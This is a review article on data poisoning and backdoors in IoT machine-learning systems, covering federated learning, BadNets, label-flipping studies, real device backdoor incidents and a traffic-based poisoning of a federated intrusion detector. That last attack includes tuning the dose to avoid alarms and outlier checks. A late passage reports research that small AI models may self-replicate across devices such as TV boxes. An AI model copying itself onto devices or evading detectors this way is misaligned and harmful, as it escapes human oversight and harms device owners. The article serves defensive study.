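# Backdoors and data poisoning in Internet of Things systems: how the attacks work and which defences hold

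## Connected devices, the models they train, and what a backdoor is

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects with a network connection, such as cameras, electricity meters, wearables, smart plugs and vibration sensors on factory pumps. These devices record their surroundings, and many machine-learning models (programs that derive their behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote) train on the recordings. Whoever controls some of the devices can therefore influence what the models learn. Data poisoning means altering training data to change what a model learns. One form leaves a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

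### Devices, gateway and cloud

*Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (Alfous and Kuniyilh, 2026) divides an IoT system into three layers, which are the devices, the edge and the cloud. Devices collect data and at most run a small model on it. In a home, the edge is the gateway, the router or local computer that connects the devices to the internet. The gateway may also train its own model. The cloud combines data or models from many gateways. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* uses four layers (perception, network, middleware and application), but three are enough to follow data from a sensor to a model.

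In *DÏoT*, Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) built an intrusion detection system for smart homes, software that watches network traffic and raises an alarm at signs of attack. The home's gateway does the detecting, because plugs, cameras and kettles rarely have the memory or power for it. The gateway identifies each device's type, then turns every packet to or from the device into a symbol, using seven characteristics such as the packet's direction, its length and the time since the previous packet. A small recurrent neural network, a kind of model suited to sequences, takes the last 20 symbols and estimates how probable the next one is. A packet with an estimated probability below 1% counts as anomalous, and the gateway raises an alarm when more than half of the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous. A cloud service keeps one model per device type and improves it with what gateways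 in other homes have learned.

Separate models for each device type help because a device such as a kettle has only a few functions, so its normal traffic varies little and unusual traffic is easy to spot. A single model for all devices would have raised about eight false alarms a day in the researchers' test homes. The per-type models raised none in a week across 14 devices. They also flagged 95.6% of the attack windows from five devices that the researchers had infected with Mirai, malware that takes over poorly secured devices and uses them to flood other computers with traffic. *Self-adaptive Traffic Anomaly Detection System for IoT Smart Home Environments* (2024) describes a more recent system of this kind, which runs on a Linux computer connected to a household router. It either discards anomalous traffic or passes it to a honeypot, a decoy server for studying attackers.

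### Three ways to train the model

In central training, all the data is collected in one place and used to train one model. Ferrag, Friha and colleagues call this the traditional approach in *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*. In the smart home, every gateway would upload its traffic records to the cloud service. The operator could then inspect the records before training, which helps defend against poisoning, but households would have to hand over a log of what their devices do and when.

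Federated learning leaves the data where it is. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the procedure, which runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each participant trains it further on local data and sends back the changed model, and the server averages what it receives. The new shared model w is

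w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

where k is the number of participants, w₁ to wₖ are their local models (long lists of numerical parameters), n₁ to nₖ are the numbers of examples each one trained on, and n is the total. In words: average the models, and let each count in proportion to its data. Take three gateways with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples. Their models get weights of 10%, 30% and 60%. If one particular parameter stands at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 in the three local models, the shared model gets 0.44.

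This rule, called federated averaging, is the most widely used, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). It works best when the local models start from the same values. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values, the result was a bad model, but when the networks shared a starting point, the average performed better than either one. The rule must also handle uneven data, whose distribution differs between participants (called non-IID in the literature), because households differ. The loss of accuracy can be small. When Nguyen and colleagues divided their training data among 15 simulated gateways, the detection rate fell from 95.60% to 94.07%, still without false alarms.

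McMahan and colleagues say federated learning has a security benefit because it limits the attack surface to the device, while central training exposes both the device and the cloud. That argument suits a well-maintained phone better than a cheap camera with a factory password. Keeping the data on the device also creates a security risk, because the server cannot check data it never sees, and a malicious participant can send it any model.

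The third arrangement, continual learning, means updating a deployed model on new data while trying to preserve what it learned before. Alfous and Kuniyilh list the reasons why IoT models need it, including sensor drift, ageing hardware, firmware upgrades and changes in how people use their devices. A camera that gets new firmware may start to send packets of a different length, which a gateway with last year's model would treat as an attack. But a neural network retrained only on the new traffic tends to lose what it learned from the old. One common remedy is a replay buffer, a store of old examples mixed into later training. Continual learning can be combined with either of the other arrangements, and the gateways in DÏoT regularly retrain their shared models. This retraining gives attackers further chances to poison a model after it has been deployed.

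### Poisoning and evasion

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker inserts or modifies a subset of the training data. The attacker may aim to degrade the model's performance generally or to cause a targeted error.

General degradation makes the model perform poorly overall. In an early case from 2008, attackers sent spam containing many words from legitimate mail. The spam filters learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. Similarly, an attacker could flood a smart-home gateway with erratic traffic while it is learning, so that it later classifies almost any traffic as normal. These attacks are fairly easy to notice because they lower the usual measures of accuracy.

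A targeted error leaves overall performance largely intact but changes the answer for a few chosen cases. The attacker might only want the gateway to accept one specific connection, such as one from the camera to an outside server. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) treats backdoors as a third category beside these two. The NIST taxonomy groups them with targeted poisoning as violations of a model's integrity, which seems more natural, since a backdoor is a targeted error that the attacker can switch on.

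The smart-home gateway is a soft target in that an attacker can poison its training data without falsifying labels. Nobody labels the training traffic as harmless or malicious, and the gateway treats whatever a device sends during the learning period as normal.

Evasion is easy to confuse with poisoning, but it alters an input to fool a finished model and doesn't touch the model's training. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) makes the same distinction, based on whether the attacker can manipulate training data or only the data the model receives in use. Suppose malware on the camera searches the network for other victims. If it spaces out its packets until they resemble ordinary camera traffic, that is evasion, and the gateway's model stays unchanged. If it sends its search traffic while the gateway is still learning, so that the model learns to treat such traffic as normal, that is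 poisoning. An evasion attacker can also choose changes to the input systematically. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) does this using a classifier's gradient, the direction in which small changes to an input shift its score fastest.

A sticker on a stop sign can be used in either kind of attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker designs a sticker that an honestly trained network happens to misread. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) instead trained a network to read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. Because they trained the network to respond to the sticker, they could choose the sticker first and make it as inconspicuous as they liked.

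### Two kinds of backdoor

That network had a model backdoor. Alfous and Kuniyilh give the standard definition in two equations:

f(x) = y and f(x ⊕ δ) = y*

Here f is the trained model, x is an input without the trigger, and y is the correct answer. The trigger is δ, the same input with the trigger added is x ⊕ δ, and the answer the attacker wants is y*. In the smart home, x could be a window of packets from a camera that Mirai has infected, and the correct answer y is "alarm". If the attacker has planted a backdoor, adding a rare packet pattern to the same window makes the model output y*, "normal". In this literature, a "clean" input is one without the trigger, whether or not it is harmless.

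Real models make mistakes, so the first equation never holds for every x. Gu and colleagues state the requirement more practically. The model must reach the accuracy the user demands on a private set of test examples, and it must answer differently from an honestly trained model on inputs with the trigger. The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, because the user's test examples do not contain a trigger that only the attacker knows.

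Device engineers also use the word "backdoor", but they mean hidden access built into or planted in a device's firmware, software or management service. An example of a device backdoor is an undocumented maintenance account that lets anyone who knows the password run commands on a camera. An investigator can in principle find that account in the code and delete it. A model backdoor consists of parameter values that look much like any others, so it has no comparable location. Of the two, the NIST taxonomy covers only model backdoors, and it leaves attacks on the platforms around a model to conventional cybersecurity.

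A backdoor in a device can let an attacker plant one in a model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. A hijacked camera can provide both, by sending poisoned traffic while the gateway's model is being trained and traffic containing the trigger afterwards. The attacker must be able to change what the camera sends, not just watch its video feed, and enough of the altered traffic must enter training to affect the model.

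Either kind of backdoor can exist without the other. Most hijacked cameras are never used to tamper with anyone's training data, and a dishonest contractor who trains the model can plant a backdoor in it without access to any device. Closing the hidden account on the camera does not repair the model, which keeps the learned behaviour until someone retrains or cleans it.

DÏoT, by Nguyen and colleagues, assumes that devices may be vulnerable but are not compromised when the manufacturer releases them, which leaves time to learn their clean behaviour before an attacker arrives. For the smart plugs they tested, this took less than 25 hours of traffic, or about two and a half hours from each of ten homes. A device that leaves the factory with a backdoor breaks the assumption, because it may never have a clean period.

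### Measuring an attack

Researchers report three figures for nearly every backdoor experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of training data that the attacker has altered or supplied. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's intended output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 gateways each contribute 500 windows of traffic, 10,000 in total, and that an attacker in one home supplies 200 of those windows. Researchers train a model on all the windows and test it on 1,000 clean windows and on 400 windows of attack traffic with the trigger added. For comparison, they train a second model without the 200 poisoned windows.

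| Measure | Poisoned model | Honest model |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 200 of 10,000 = 2% | 0% |
| Clean accuracy | 970 of 1,000 = 97% | 975 of 1,000 = 97.5% |
| Attack success rate | 360 of 400 = 90% | 12 of 400 = 3% |

The half-point loss in clean accuracy would be too small to raise suspicion. The clean model's 3% is a useful baseline because any detector misses some attacks, regardless of the trigger. The 400 windows should also all contain attacks, since harmless windows would be classified as "normal" anyway and inflate the success rate.

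The poisoning rate is the figure most likely to mislead, because there are several defensible ways to define it. The attacker in this example controls 5% of the participants and altered 40% of the data in one home, or 2% of all the data. These figures suggest very different levels of effort. Gu and colleagues define the rate as a fraction of the original training set and then add that many poisoned copies to it, so a rate of 10% by their definition is about 9% of the data the model is trained on.

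### Where the idea came from

Attacks on learning systems are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could get it past a filter, a type of attack called evasion. The first known poisoning attack came in 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) introduced a general mathematical method for poisoning. They looked for the single extra training example that would most harm a support vector machine, a popular type of classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. They started from an ordinary example with the wrong label, calculated how small changes to it would affect the classifier's error, changed it in the direction that raised the error most,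 and repeated the process. The task was to tell two handwritten digits apart after training on 100 images. In the runs they present, one added example raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker knows the full training set, an assumption they call generally unrealistic but use as a worst case. The damage was general, so anyone who measured accuracy could see it.

BadNets removed that giveaway in 2017. Gu and colleagues added copies of training images with a small bright mark in the corner and a label chosen by the attacker. In the digit experiments with a single-pixel mark, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of marked images. The attack worked less well on traffic signs. With each of three stickers as the trigger, the network classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs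 as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and 90.2%, 89.3% and 87.1% for the three backdoored ones. The worst of the three lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, which a careful buyer might well have noticed. A yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near the researchers' office also triggered the backdoor.

The attacker in BadNets trains the model, with access to the whole training set and the ability to change the learning procedure. Gu and colleagues adjusted the training settings in some of their digit-recognition experiments to get the network to learn properly. Someone who has hijacked a camera, by contrast, can supply data but cannot control how the gateway learns from it.

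## How a compromised device becomes a source of poisoned data

To poison a model through a device such as a camera, an attacker must gain control of the device, change the data it sends, get that data past the gateway or cloud service that collects it, and have enough of it end up in a training set. The defender can apply a different check at each step.

### The path from device to training set

The attacker first needs enough control to change the device's output. Ordinary device security guards against this: no shared factory passwords, prompt updates, a login on every management page, and secure boot, which lets a device start only software that its manufacturer has signed. Secure boot does not block a backdoor in software that the manufacturer has signed.

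An attacker who controls a device can corrupt its readings or its traffic. Malicious software on a pump's vibration sensor can report false readings, but the operator can compare them with something the attacker doesn't control, such as the pump's power consumption. The traffic that a smart-home gateway learns from is easier to corrupt because the attacker doesn't have to forge anything. The malware's network activity is real traffic, and the gateway records it correctly. The best check is to compare the device's traffic with that of the same product in other homes, but this fails if those units are infected too.

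For the attack to work, the gateway or cloud service must then accept the data. It can require each device to sign its readings with its own cryptographic key, which blocks devices without a recognised key. But a hijacked device signs false readings with its genuine key, so a valid signature shows which device sent a reading, not whether the reading is true. Attestation, in which a device proves to a server what software it is running, can catch some hijacked devices.

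The last step is training, and an operator does not have to train on everything it collects. It can hold new data back for a few weeks, so that a compromise discovered in that time affects only the held data. It can also discard outliers, limit how much any one device contributes, and record which device supplied each example so that it can remove them later. These checks suit central training. In federated learning the server never sees the data, so the gateway has to do the checking, which does not help if the attacker controls the gateway.

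A little arithmetic shows how much the attacker loses along the way. Suppose N devices contribute equal amounts of data and C of them are compromised. The attacker alters a share a of what those devices send, and a share q of the altered data gets past the checks. If the checks let all honest data through, then

poisoning rate = C·a·q / (C·a·q + N − C·a)

In an invented example, an attacker controls 20 of 1,000 devices and alters half of their data, and 40% of the altered data passes the checks. The altered data equals the output of 10 devices, of which 4 devices' worth remains alongside 990 devices' worth of unaltered data. The poisoning rate is therefore 4/994, or about 0.4%, although the attacker controls 2% of the devices.

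If all 1,000 devices left the factory with the same backdoor and the other numbers stayed the same, the poisoning rate would be 200/700, or 29%. The actual rate would probably be higher, because outlier filters work badly when half the data is altered. The attacker's share of the devices behind one model therefore matters more than the total number of devices in a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control). Because DÏoT trains a separate model for each device type, a backdoor in one popular product could dominate that product's model while affecting a tiny fraction of all devices. It would also break the assumption, made by many federated learning defences, that a majority of participants are honest.

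### Backdoors installed before sale

In June 2025 the FBI warned of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of devices that included TV streaming boxes, digital projectors, picture frames and car infotainment systems (*Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity*, 2025). Most of the infected devices came from manufacturers in China. According to a summary by Claremont Graduate University (2025), the backdoor reached them in three ways. Some devices left the factory with it, some downloaded it from the attackers' server when first switched on, and others were infected when the owner unknowingly installed it with an app from an unofficial marketplace.

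In the x.cpe case, more of the blame falls on the manufacturer. In late October 2026, Google and several partners took down the servers behind a backdoor on more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. Google concludes "with high confidence" in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) that the manufacturer, Videostrong, developed and ran the backdoor for profit and sold access to criminals. Videostrong is based in Shenzhen and makes boxes under its own name and for other brands. Google does not believe that a rogue insider or a mistake was responsible, according to The Hacker News in *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). The security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 infected devices across 206 models between June and October, and regards that as a minimum.

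These were certified Android devices. Arntz reports in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (2026) that, according to Google, Videostrong passed the compatibility and security tests by loading the malicious code only after a box's first start. A test of a new unit would therefore have found nothing wrong, and an operator who checks devices only when they join the network would miss such code for the same reason.

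The backdoor ran with system-level privileges. Its operators could install apps without the owner's knowledge, run commands, capture the screen and map the home network, which is enough control to change what a device sends. Most of the infected devices were TV boxes, whose readings few people would want to train a model on. But The Hacker News also lists infected telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs. The telehealth devices are the most worrying because a medical model might be trained on their measurements, though the report describes no tampering with those measurements.

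Taking down the servers did not clean the boxes. The backdoor is in the firmware, and Arntz writes that it reinstalls itself at the next restart if the owner deletes it. Other criminals might find a way to use it. The takedown date is therefore a poor guide to when data from such devices became safe to train on again.

Intent is harder to judge for routers made by Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics, known as ZBT or Zbtlink. In August 2026 the security company VulnCheck disclosed what it called two factory implants in the firmware, after reporting another earlier that month in at least 20 Zbtlink models. One of the two contacts an outside server and runs the commands it receives. The other waits for incoming connections behind an authentication check that VulnCheck considers ineffective. Either would let a stranger run commands as root, the account with full control of the system, according to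 The Hacker News' *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* (2026).

VulnCheck infers from what the first implant's code can do that it is a surveillance tool, but a badly designed remote-maintenance feature could have many of the same abilities. The distinction hardly matters for poisoning, because an outsider could use either one. But there is little evidence of actual harm. VulnCheck found 203 routers in 22 countries that responded to its probe for the second implant, which shows that they were exposed but not that anyone had broken into them.

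### Other ways in

An attacker can also reach many devices at once through the service that manages them. GL.iNet, a Chinese company best known for small travel routers, offers a cloud service called GoodCloud for managing its products remotely. On 20 November 2026 it discovered that attackers had compromised GoodCloud and used it to install malware on customers' routers, as Zorz reports in *GL.iNet cloud compromise hits routers and KVMs, older backdoors also found* (2026). One of the company's service partners checked 199 routers under its own management and found signs of this attack, an older backdoor or both on 166 of them:

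- 24 had a remote command line with root access.
- 49 had an older backdoor installed and running.
- On 93 more, the attacker had run a command as root.

That is 83% of the routers checked, but they all belong to one firm's clients, and GL.iNet had not yet established how many devices the attack affected overall. Some users reported backdoors dating from 2025, so some may have gone unnoticed for months.

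Routers matter more than TV boxes here because they can serve as gateways. A hijacked gateway may record the data, select it and train the local model, which gives its attacker a position close to that of the attacker in BadNets, by Gu and colleagues. Encryption only partly limits what the attacker can do. An attacker on a router cannot secretly rewrite a properly encrypted message from a sensor, but can delay or drop it, and can falsify the router's own traffic log.

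Cleaning the router may not end the problem either. The service partner, quoted by Zorz, warned that the attacker could have copied every key and password on the device, and that the owner has to revoke them on the systems that accept them. If one of those keys identifies the router to a training service, someone could keep submitting data under the router's identity from another machine.

A single software flaw can be enough to compromise a device. The Siemens SIMATIC IoT2050 is a small industrial computer that links machines and sensors to other systems. It can run Node-RED, a tool engineers use to set the path data takes from one device or program to the next. On affected versions, anyone who could reach the Node-RED interface could create these paths without logging in and run code with the highest privileges. Siemens published an advisory in August 2026, and a fixed version is available.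 VulnCheck had observed attacks by 30 October, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Siemens IoT2050 Flaw to Plant Remote Command Backdoors* (2026). Some attacks tried to install a bot, a program that carries out the attacker's commands. Others left an entry point that would survive a restart and let the attacker send commands later.

VulnCheck saw these attacks on its own decoys (honeypots), so they are evidence of attempts but don't show how many real factories were affected. This case still comes closest to the poisoning scenario, because the interface the attackers abused is also where engineers set what happens to a reading before it reaches a database. An intruder who understood the plant could change the data there without touching the sensors.

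Finally, someone can take the device away. Hackers removed a number-plate camera made by Flock, copied much of its stored data and recovered an encryption key, according to an investigation by WIRED and 404 Media that IOT Insider describes in *Camera hack highlights physical security risks for IoT* (2026). The camera had kept around 28 images of a typical passing vehicle. The article describes theft of data but no alteration. To poison a model, the hackers would have had to put a modified camera back in place or impersonate the original. Whether the recovered key would help them do so depends on what it protects.

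### What the attackers did with the devices

These incidents show that attackers can get the access that poisoning requires, but investigators report that the attackers used it for other purposes. None is a confirmed case in which device data poisoned a deployed model.

| Devices | Data an attacker could alter | What the reports describe |
|---|---|---|
| x.cpe boxes | The box's own traffic, and readings from the few medical devices | Proxies, ad fraud, spying, further malware |
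| ZBT routers | Logs of traffic from every device behind the router | Exposed routers, with no confirmed break-ins among the 203 |
| GL.iNet routers | Logs of traffic from every device behind the router | Malware, root access and commands run by the attacker |
| Siemens IoT2050 | Industrial readings that pass through the computer | Attempts to install bots and backdoors on decoys |
| Flock camera | Images from that camera, if someone returned it to use | Copied data and a recovered key |

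Both large botnets mainly provided proxies. A residential proxy passes other people's internet traffic through a home connection, which hides the real origin of criminal activity, as the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains. This can get the owners of infected devices into trouble with the authorities, according to EFF, a digital-rights organisation. Other botnets knock their targets offline, as Mirai did. Bitsight's *RapperBot* describes one that goes from infection to such an attack "in a Split Second", according to its subtitle.

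People who investigate botnets examine firmware, control servers and network traffic. They have little reason to inspect a model that another company trained on the devices' data, and a well-made backdoor barely affects the model's usual accuracy figures. Investigators could therefore miss poisoning even if their work is otherwise thorough.

Ordinary criminals have more incentive to use a compromised device as a proxy than to poison data with it. A proxy earns money from the first day, while poisoned data pays only if it enters training, survives the checks, changes the model and causes a mistake the attacker can profit from. Someone with a specific target, such as a rival's factory or a particular building's alarm system, has a better reason to poison data, but would probably want a few well-placed devices rather than a million TV boxes.

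Attackers need less effort now that they can buy access to devices. Videostrong loaded its customers' software modules onto the boxes for a fee, so a customer did not need to know how to break into one. Software that altered readings would technically be one more module. It would be harder to find out who trains on the data and what they do with it.

Device malware could also contaminate a model without anyone intending it. If a backdoored TV box is already relaying strangers' traffic during the gateway's learning period, the gateway may learn to treat that traffic as normal for a TV box. It would then miss the activity it is meant to detect, although this is not a model backdoor because no one has chosen a trigger or a target.

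### Why connected devices are exposed

Many connected devices are left unattended. A number-plate camera stands at the roadside and a meter may hang on an outside wall, whereas a server is usually in a locked room. An attacker with physical access can open the case, swap the device for another, or leave the electronics alone and interfere with what the sensor measures, for instance by warming a thermometer. In that last case every software check passes, because the device accurately reports conditions that the attacker has changed.

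The data then arrives without verified labels. People can check whether a picture shows a cat, but nobody can reliably tell from a second of pump vibration whether the pump will fail next month, and operators may find out only when it does. They therefore often treat data from a period without known faults as normal, much as the smart-home gateway does.

Owners seldom update their devices, and sometimes can't. An FBI (2025) notice advises people to replace end-of-life routers, install any available updates and turn off remote administration. VulnCheck's advisories for the ZBT routers listed no fixed firmware release. A fix existed for the Siemens flaw, but attackers were trying to exploit it more than two months after the advisory, presumably because they expected to find unpatched machines. In an interview for Vennavally-Rao's *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (2026),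 Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, blames poor security on the old view of such devices as low-value targets.

Devices stay in service for years, so each of these weaknesses lasts. The ZBT router in which VulnCheck found both implants cost $88 from a US supplier and ran firmware from 2019, seven years before the disclosure. Cheap devices also tend to be sold under different names. The Hacker News notes that ZBT sells the same hardware and firmware to resellers that add their own brand. An operator who wants to exclude data from a suspect manufacturer's devices from training may therefore not know which devices to exclude. A list of model names may not be enough either, because researchers who published 182 names linked to the x.cpe campaign caution that a name alone doesn't confirm an infection.

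Retraining increases the risk, because a device that is still compromised can feed altered data into each update. If a gateway retrains monthly and an intruder goes unnoticed for two years, the intruder can spread altered data thinly across 24 updates. A filter that judges each batch separately may miss such a slow change. An operator who discovers the intrusion can also retrain without the bad data, if the records show where each example came from.

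### Is the risk growing?

The number of known infections is large, but it doesn't show a trend. Investigators identified the first BADBOX botnet in 2023 and disrupted it in 2024, after which BADBOX 2.0 appeared. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (2026) reports on BADBOX 3.0, which the company calls the largest ad-fraud operation ever disclosed. This succession suggests that takedowns do not stop the business for long. Google expects its action against x.cpe's criminal customers to also cut them off from at least 10 million other infected devices, which they had reached by different means.

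These figures come from investigations that used different methods, and some of the same devices may be counted more than once. The cluster of discoveries in the second half of 2026 could also reflect more searching, since one company, VulnCheck, produced both the ZBT and the Siemens reports. The evidence supports the claim that compromised devices are plentiful and hard to clean up. It is weaker on how fast their number is rising, and it does not measure how much altered data reaches training sets.

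The best reason to expect growth is a change in what malware can do. On 12 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In it, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned that small AI models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters could run on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), the researchers stored the models' parameters with fewer bits and split the work among several devices. Papernot told Vennavally-Rao that this splitting is the new part because it removes the need for one powerful machine.

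Running a model on a TV box is only one step in replication. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the entire process. However, the tests left out some security steps that a model would still have to overcome outside the test, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Extrapolating from the historical rate of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if that rate continues, and think small self-replicating models may be possible soon afterwards.

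They also expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over a period of days. Even so, growing from one device to 1.3 million, the size of the x.cpe botnet, takes a little over 20 doublings, or about two months if we assume three days for each. Real growth would slow as vulnerable devices ran out and defenders reacted.

The variety of connected devices has given defenders some protection, because older worms exploited a specific flaw and could infect only machines that had it. Papernot's team showed in June 2026 that AI-driven malware can adapt its attack to each device it meets. The experiments concerned spreading and did not test whether such a worm could poison anything. Device variety also hinders poisoning, because an attacker must learn how each kind of device formats its readings and what values would look plausible. A program that can work out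 how to break into an unfamiliar sensor might be able to work that out as well.

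## Poisoning the systems that detect attacks in device traffic

An attacker who has hijacked a device has a clearer motive to poison the intrusion detection system than any other model, because that system is meant to detect the hijacking. The attacker can also reach it easily, since it trains on network traffic and every connected device produces some.

The access an attacker needs depends on how the detector learns. A classifier trains on traffic that someone has labelled as harmless or as an attack, so an attacker needs access to the dataset to change those labels. An anomaly detector such as DÏoT learns from unlabelled traffic, so a hijacked device can poison it just by sending traffic during the learning period.

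### Flipped labels and random noise

In label flipping, the simplest attack on a classifier, the attacker changes some labels, for instance from "attack" to "harmless", and leaves the traffic itself alone. Hijacking a camera does little to help an attacker change labels. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) suggests that an attacker could more plausibly upload a poisoned dataset to a public platform such as Kaggle, put a doctored copy of a well-known dataset on another site, or bribe someone at a company that labels data.

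In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) compared label flipping with three other crude attacks. They trained four kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a deep neural network, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine. Logistic regression is simple enough for a small device, and the last two combine the answers of many decision trees. The training data came from three public datasets. CICIoT2023 has traffic from 105 devices and 33 types of attack, Edge-IIoTset covers industrial systems, and N-BaIoT covers devices infected with the Mirai and Bashlite botnets.

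Flipped labels did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost more accuracy than the tree-based models. A random forest is partly protected because each tree trains on a different sample of the data, and the rest can outvote a few that learned from bad labels. Altering attack examples to resemble harmless traffic badly hurt logistic regression and the neural network on CICIoT2023 but had little effect on the other two datasets. Made-up abnormal examples did even less harm.

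The 40% loss is hard to interpret because the paper gives no poisoning rate. A loss that large would be alarming from flipping 1% of the labels but unremarkable from flipping half of them. The ranking of the models is more informative, provided that the researchers flipped the same share of labels for each.

Accuracy can also hide failures on rare attacks. On clean CICIoT2023 data, the random forest reached 99.29% accuracy but an F1 score of only 74.24%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the model finds. The model probably scores lower on F1 because it does badly on rare types of attack, which hardly affect accuracy. Poisoning the detector against one rare attack might not change its accuracy at all.

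Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, do state their poisoning rates. They used IoTID20, another public dataset of IoT traffic, and five learners that update with each new example, a form of continual learning. Two of the learners are single decision trees and three are groups of trees. The researchers flipped the labels of none, 40% or all of the training examples. They then repeated the runs with adversarial training, a defence that here means applying the same attack to a copy of each training batch and training on both versions. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at each poisoning rate.

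| Learner | 0% | 40% | 100% | 0%, defended | 40%, defended | 100%, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 70.3 |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8 | 19.1 | 5.8 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 54.3 |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6 | 28.6 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 90.6 |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2 | 83.9 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

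The Hoeffding tree's scores hold up when 40% of the training labels are flipped, probably because it had not learned to tell attacks from normal traffic in the first place. If 94.2% of the test examples have the same label, a program that always gives that label has an accuracy of 94.2%, a precision (averaged over both labels, weighted by size) of 0.942², or about 89%, and an F1 score of 91.4%. The Hoeffding tree, the adaptive tree and the adaptive random forest all have these scores on clean data, so three of the five learners may never have learned to detect attacks. When every training label is wrong, the program always gives the other label and its accuracy is 5.8%. The losses of leveraging bagging and streaming random patches at the 40% rate are better evidence of damage from poisoning.

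The defence made four of the five learners much worse on clean data. It did best where the attack was most extreme, raising the score of the streaming random patches learner from 5.5% to 90.6% when every label was wrong. This is probably because there are only two labels, so flipping a wrong label corrects it. When there is no attack, the same flipping would make correct labels wrong. An operator could not safely switch the defence on without knowing whether anyone is poisoning the data.

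In a separate test, Nwokoye and colleagues left the labels unchanged and randomly shifted each feature by up to 10% of its range. All five undefended learners still scored above 93% when every training example was noisy. Leveraging bagging fell to 60.7% when 40% of the examples were noisy but scored 94.2% when all of them were, so the drop looks more like chance than a trend. The researchers list repeated runs and significance tests as future work.

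They also tried drift detectors, programs that monitor a model's errors for signs that the data has changed. In the label-flipping runs, no alarm coincided with a flipped example, even though some alarms went off in runs where every training label was flipped. The detectors were therefore probably monitoring the clean test data. The plain Hoeffding tree also set off 13 alarms with no poisoning, so an operator could hardly treat an alarm as a sign of attack.

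In federated learning, averaging tends to dilute the effect of one participant's flipped labels. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, poisoned one of ten participants and found that flipped labels barely affected the shared model's accuracy and were easy to detect. Changes to the features were subtler and more effective. Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, report effects ranging from severe to almost none, depending on the training settings and the dataset. A single figure for label flipping is therefore a poor guide to how it would affect any particular detector.

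### Teaching a gateway to accept malware

DÏoT has no labels to flip, so Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues attacked it with traffic alone in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020). Three of the four researchers had also worked on DÏoT. Their attacker controls devices in some homes, but every gateway works as designed.

The attack exploits the fact that DÏoT does not raise an alarm over a few improbable packets in a window. A hijacked device can therefore mix some malware traffic into its normal traffic, ideally at a busy moment. The gateway stores the mixture as normal data and trains its local model on it, and the model then assigns the malware's packet sequences a slightly higher probability. Averaging carries this change into the shared model, which after enough rounds treats the malware traffic as normal, even in homes where no device took part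 in the poisoning.

In this attack, the malware's own traffic acts as the trigger, so the attacker does not need to add one when the real attack begins.

The attacker has to judge the dose. With too little malware traffic the model doesn't learn to accept it. With too much, the gateway raises an alarm and discards the data, or the local model ends up so unlike the others that the server can single it out. Nguyen and colleagues measure the dose at each affected gateway as

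poisoned-data rate = malicious data / benign data

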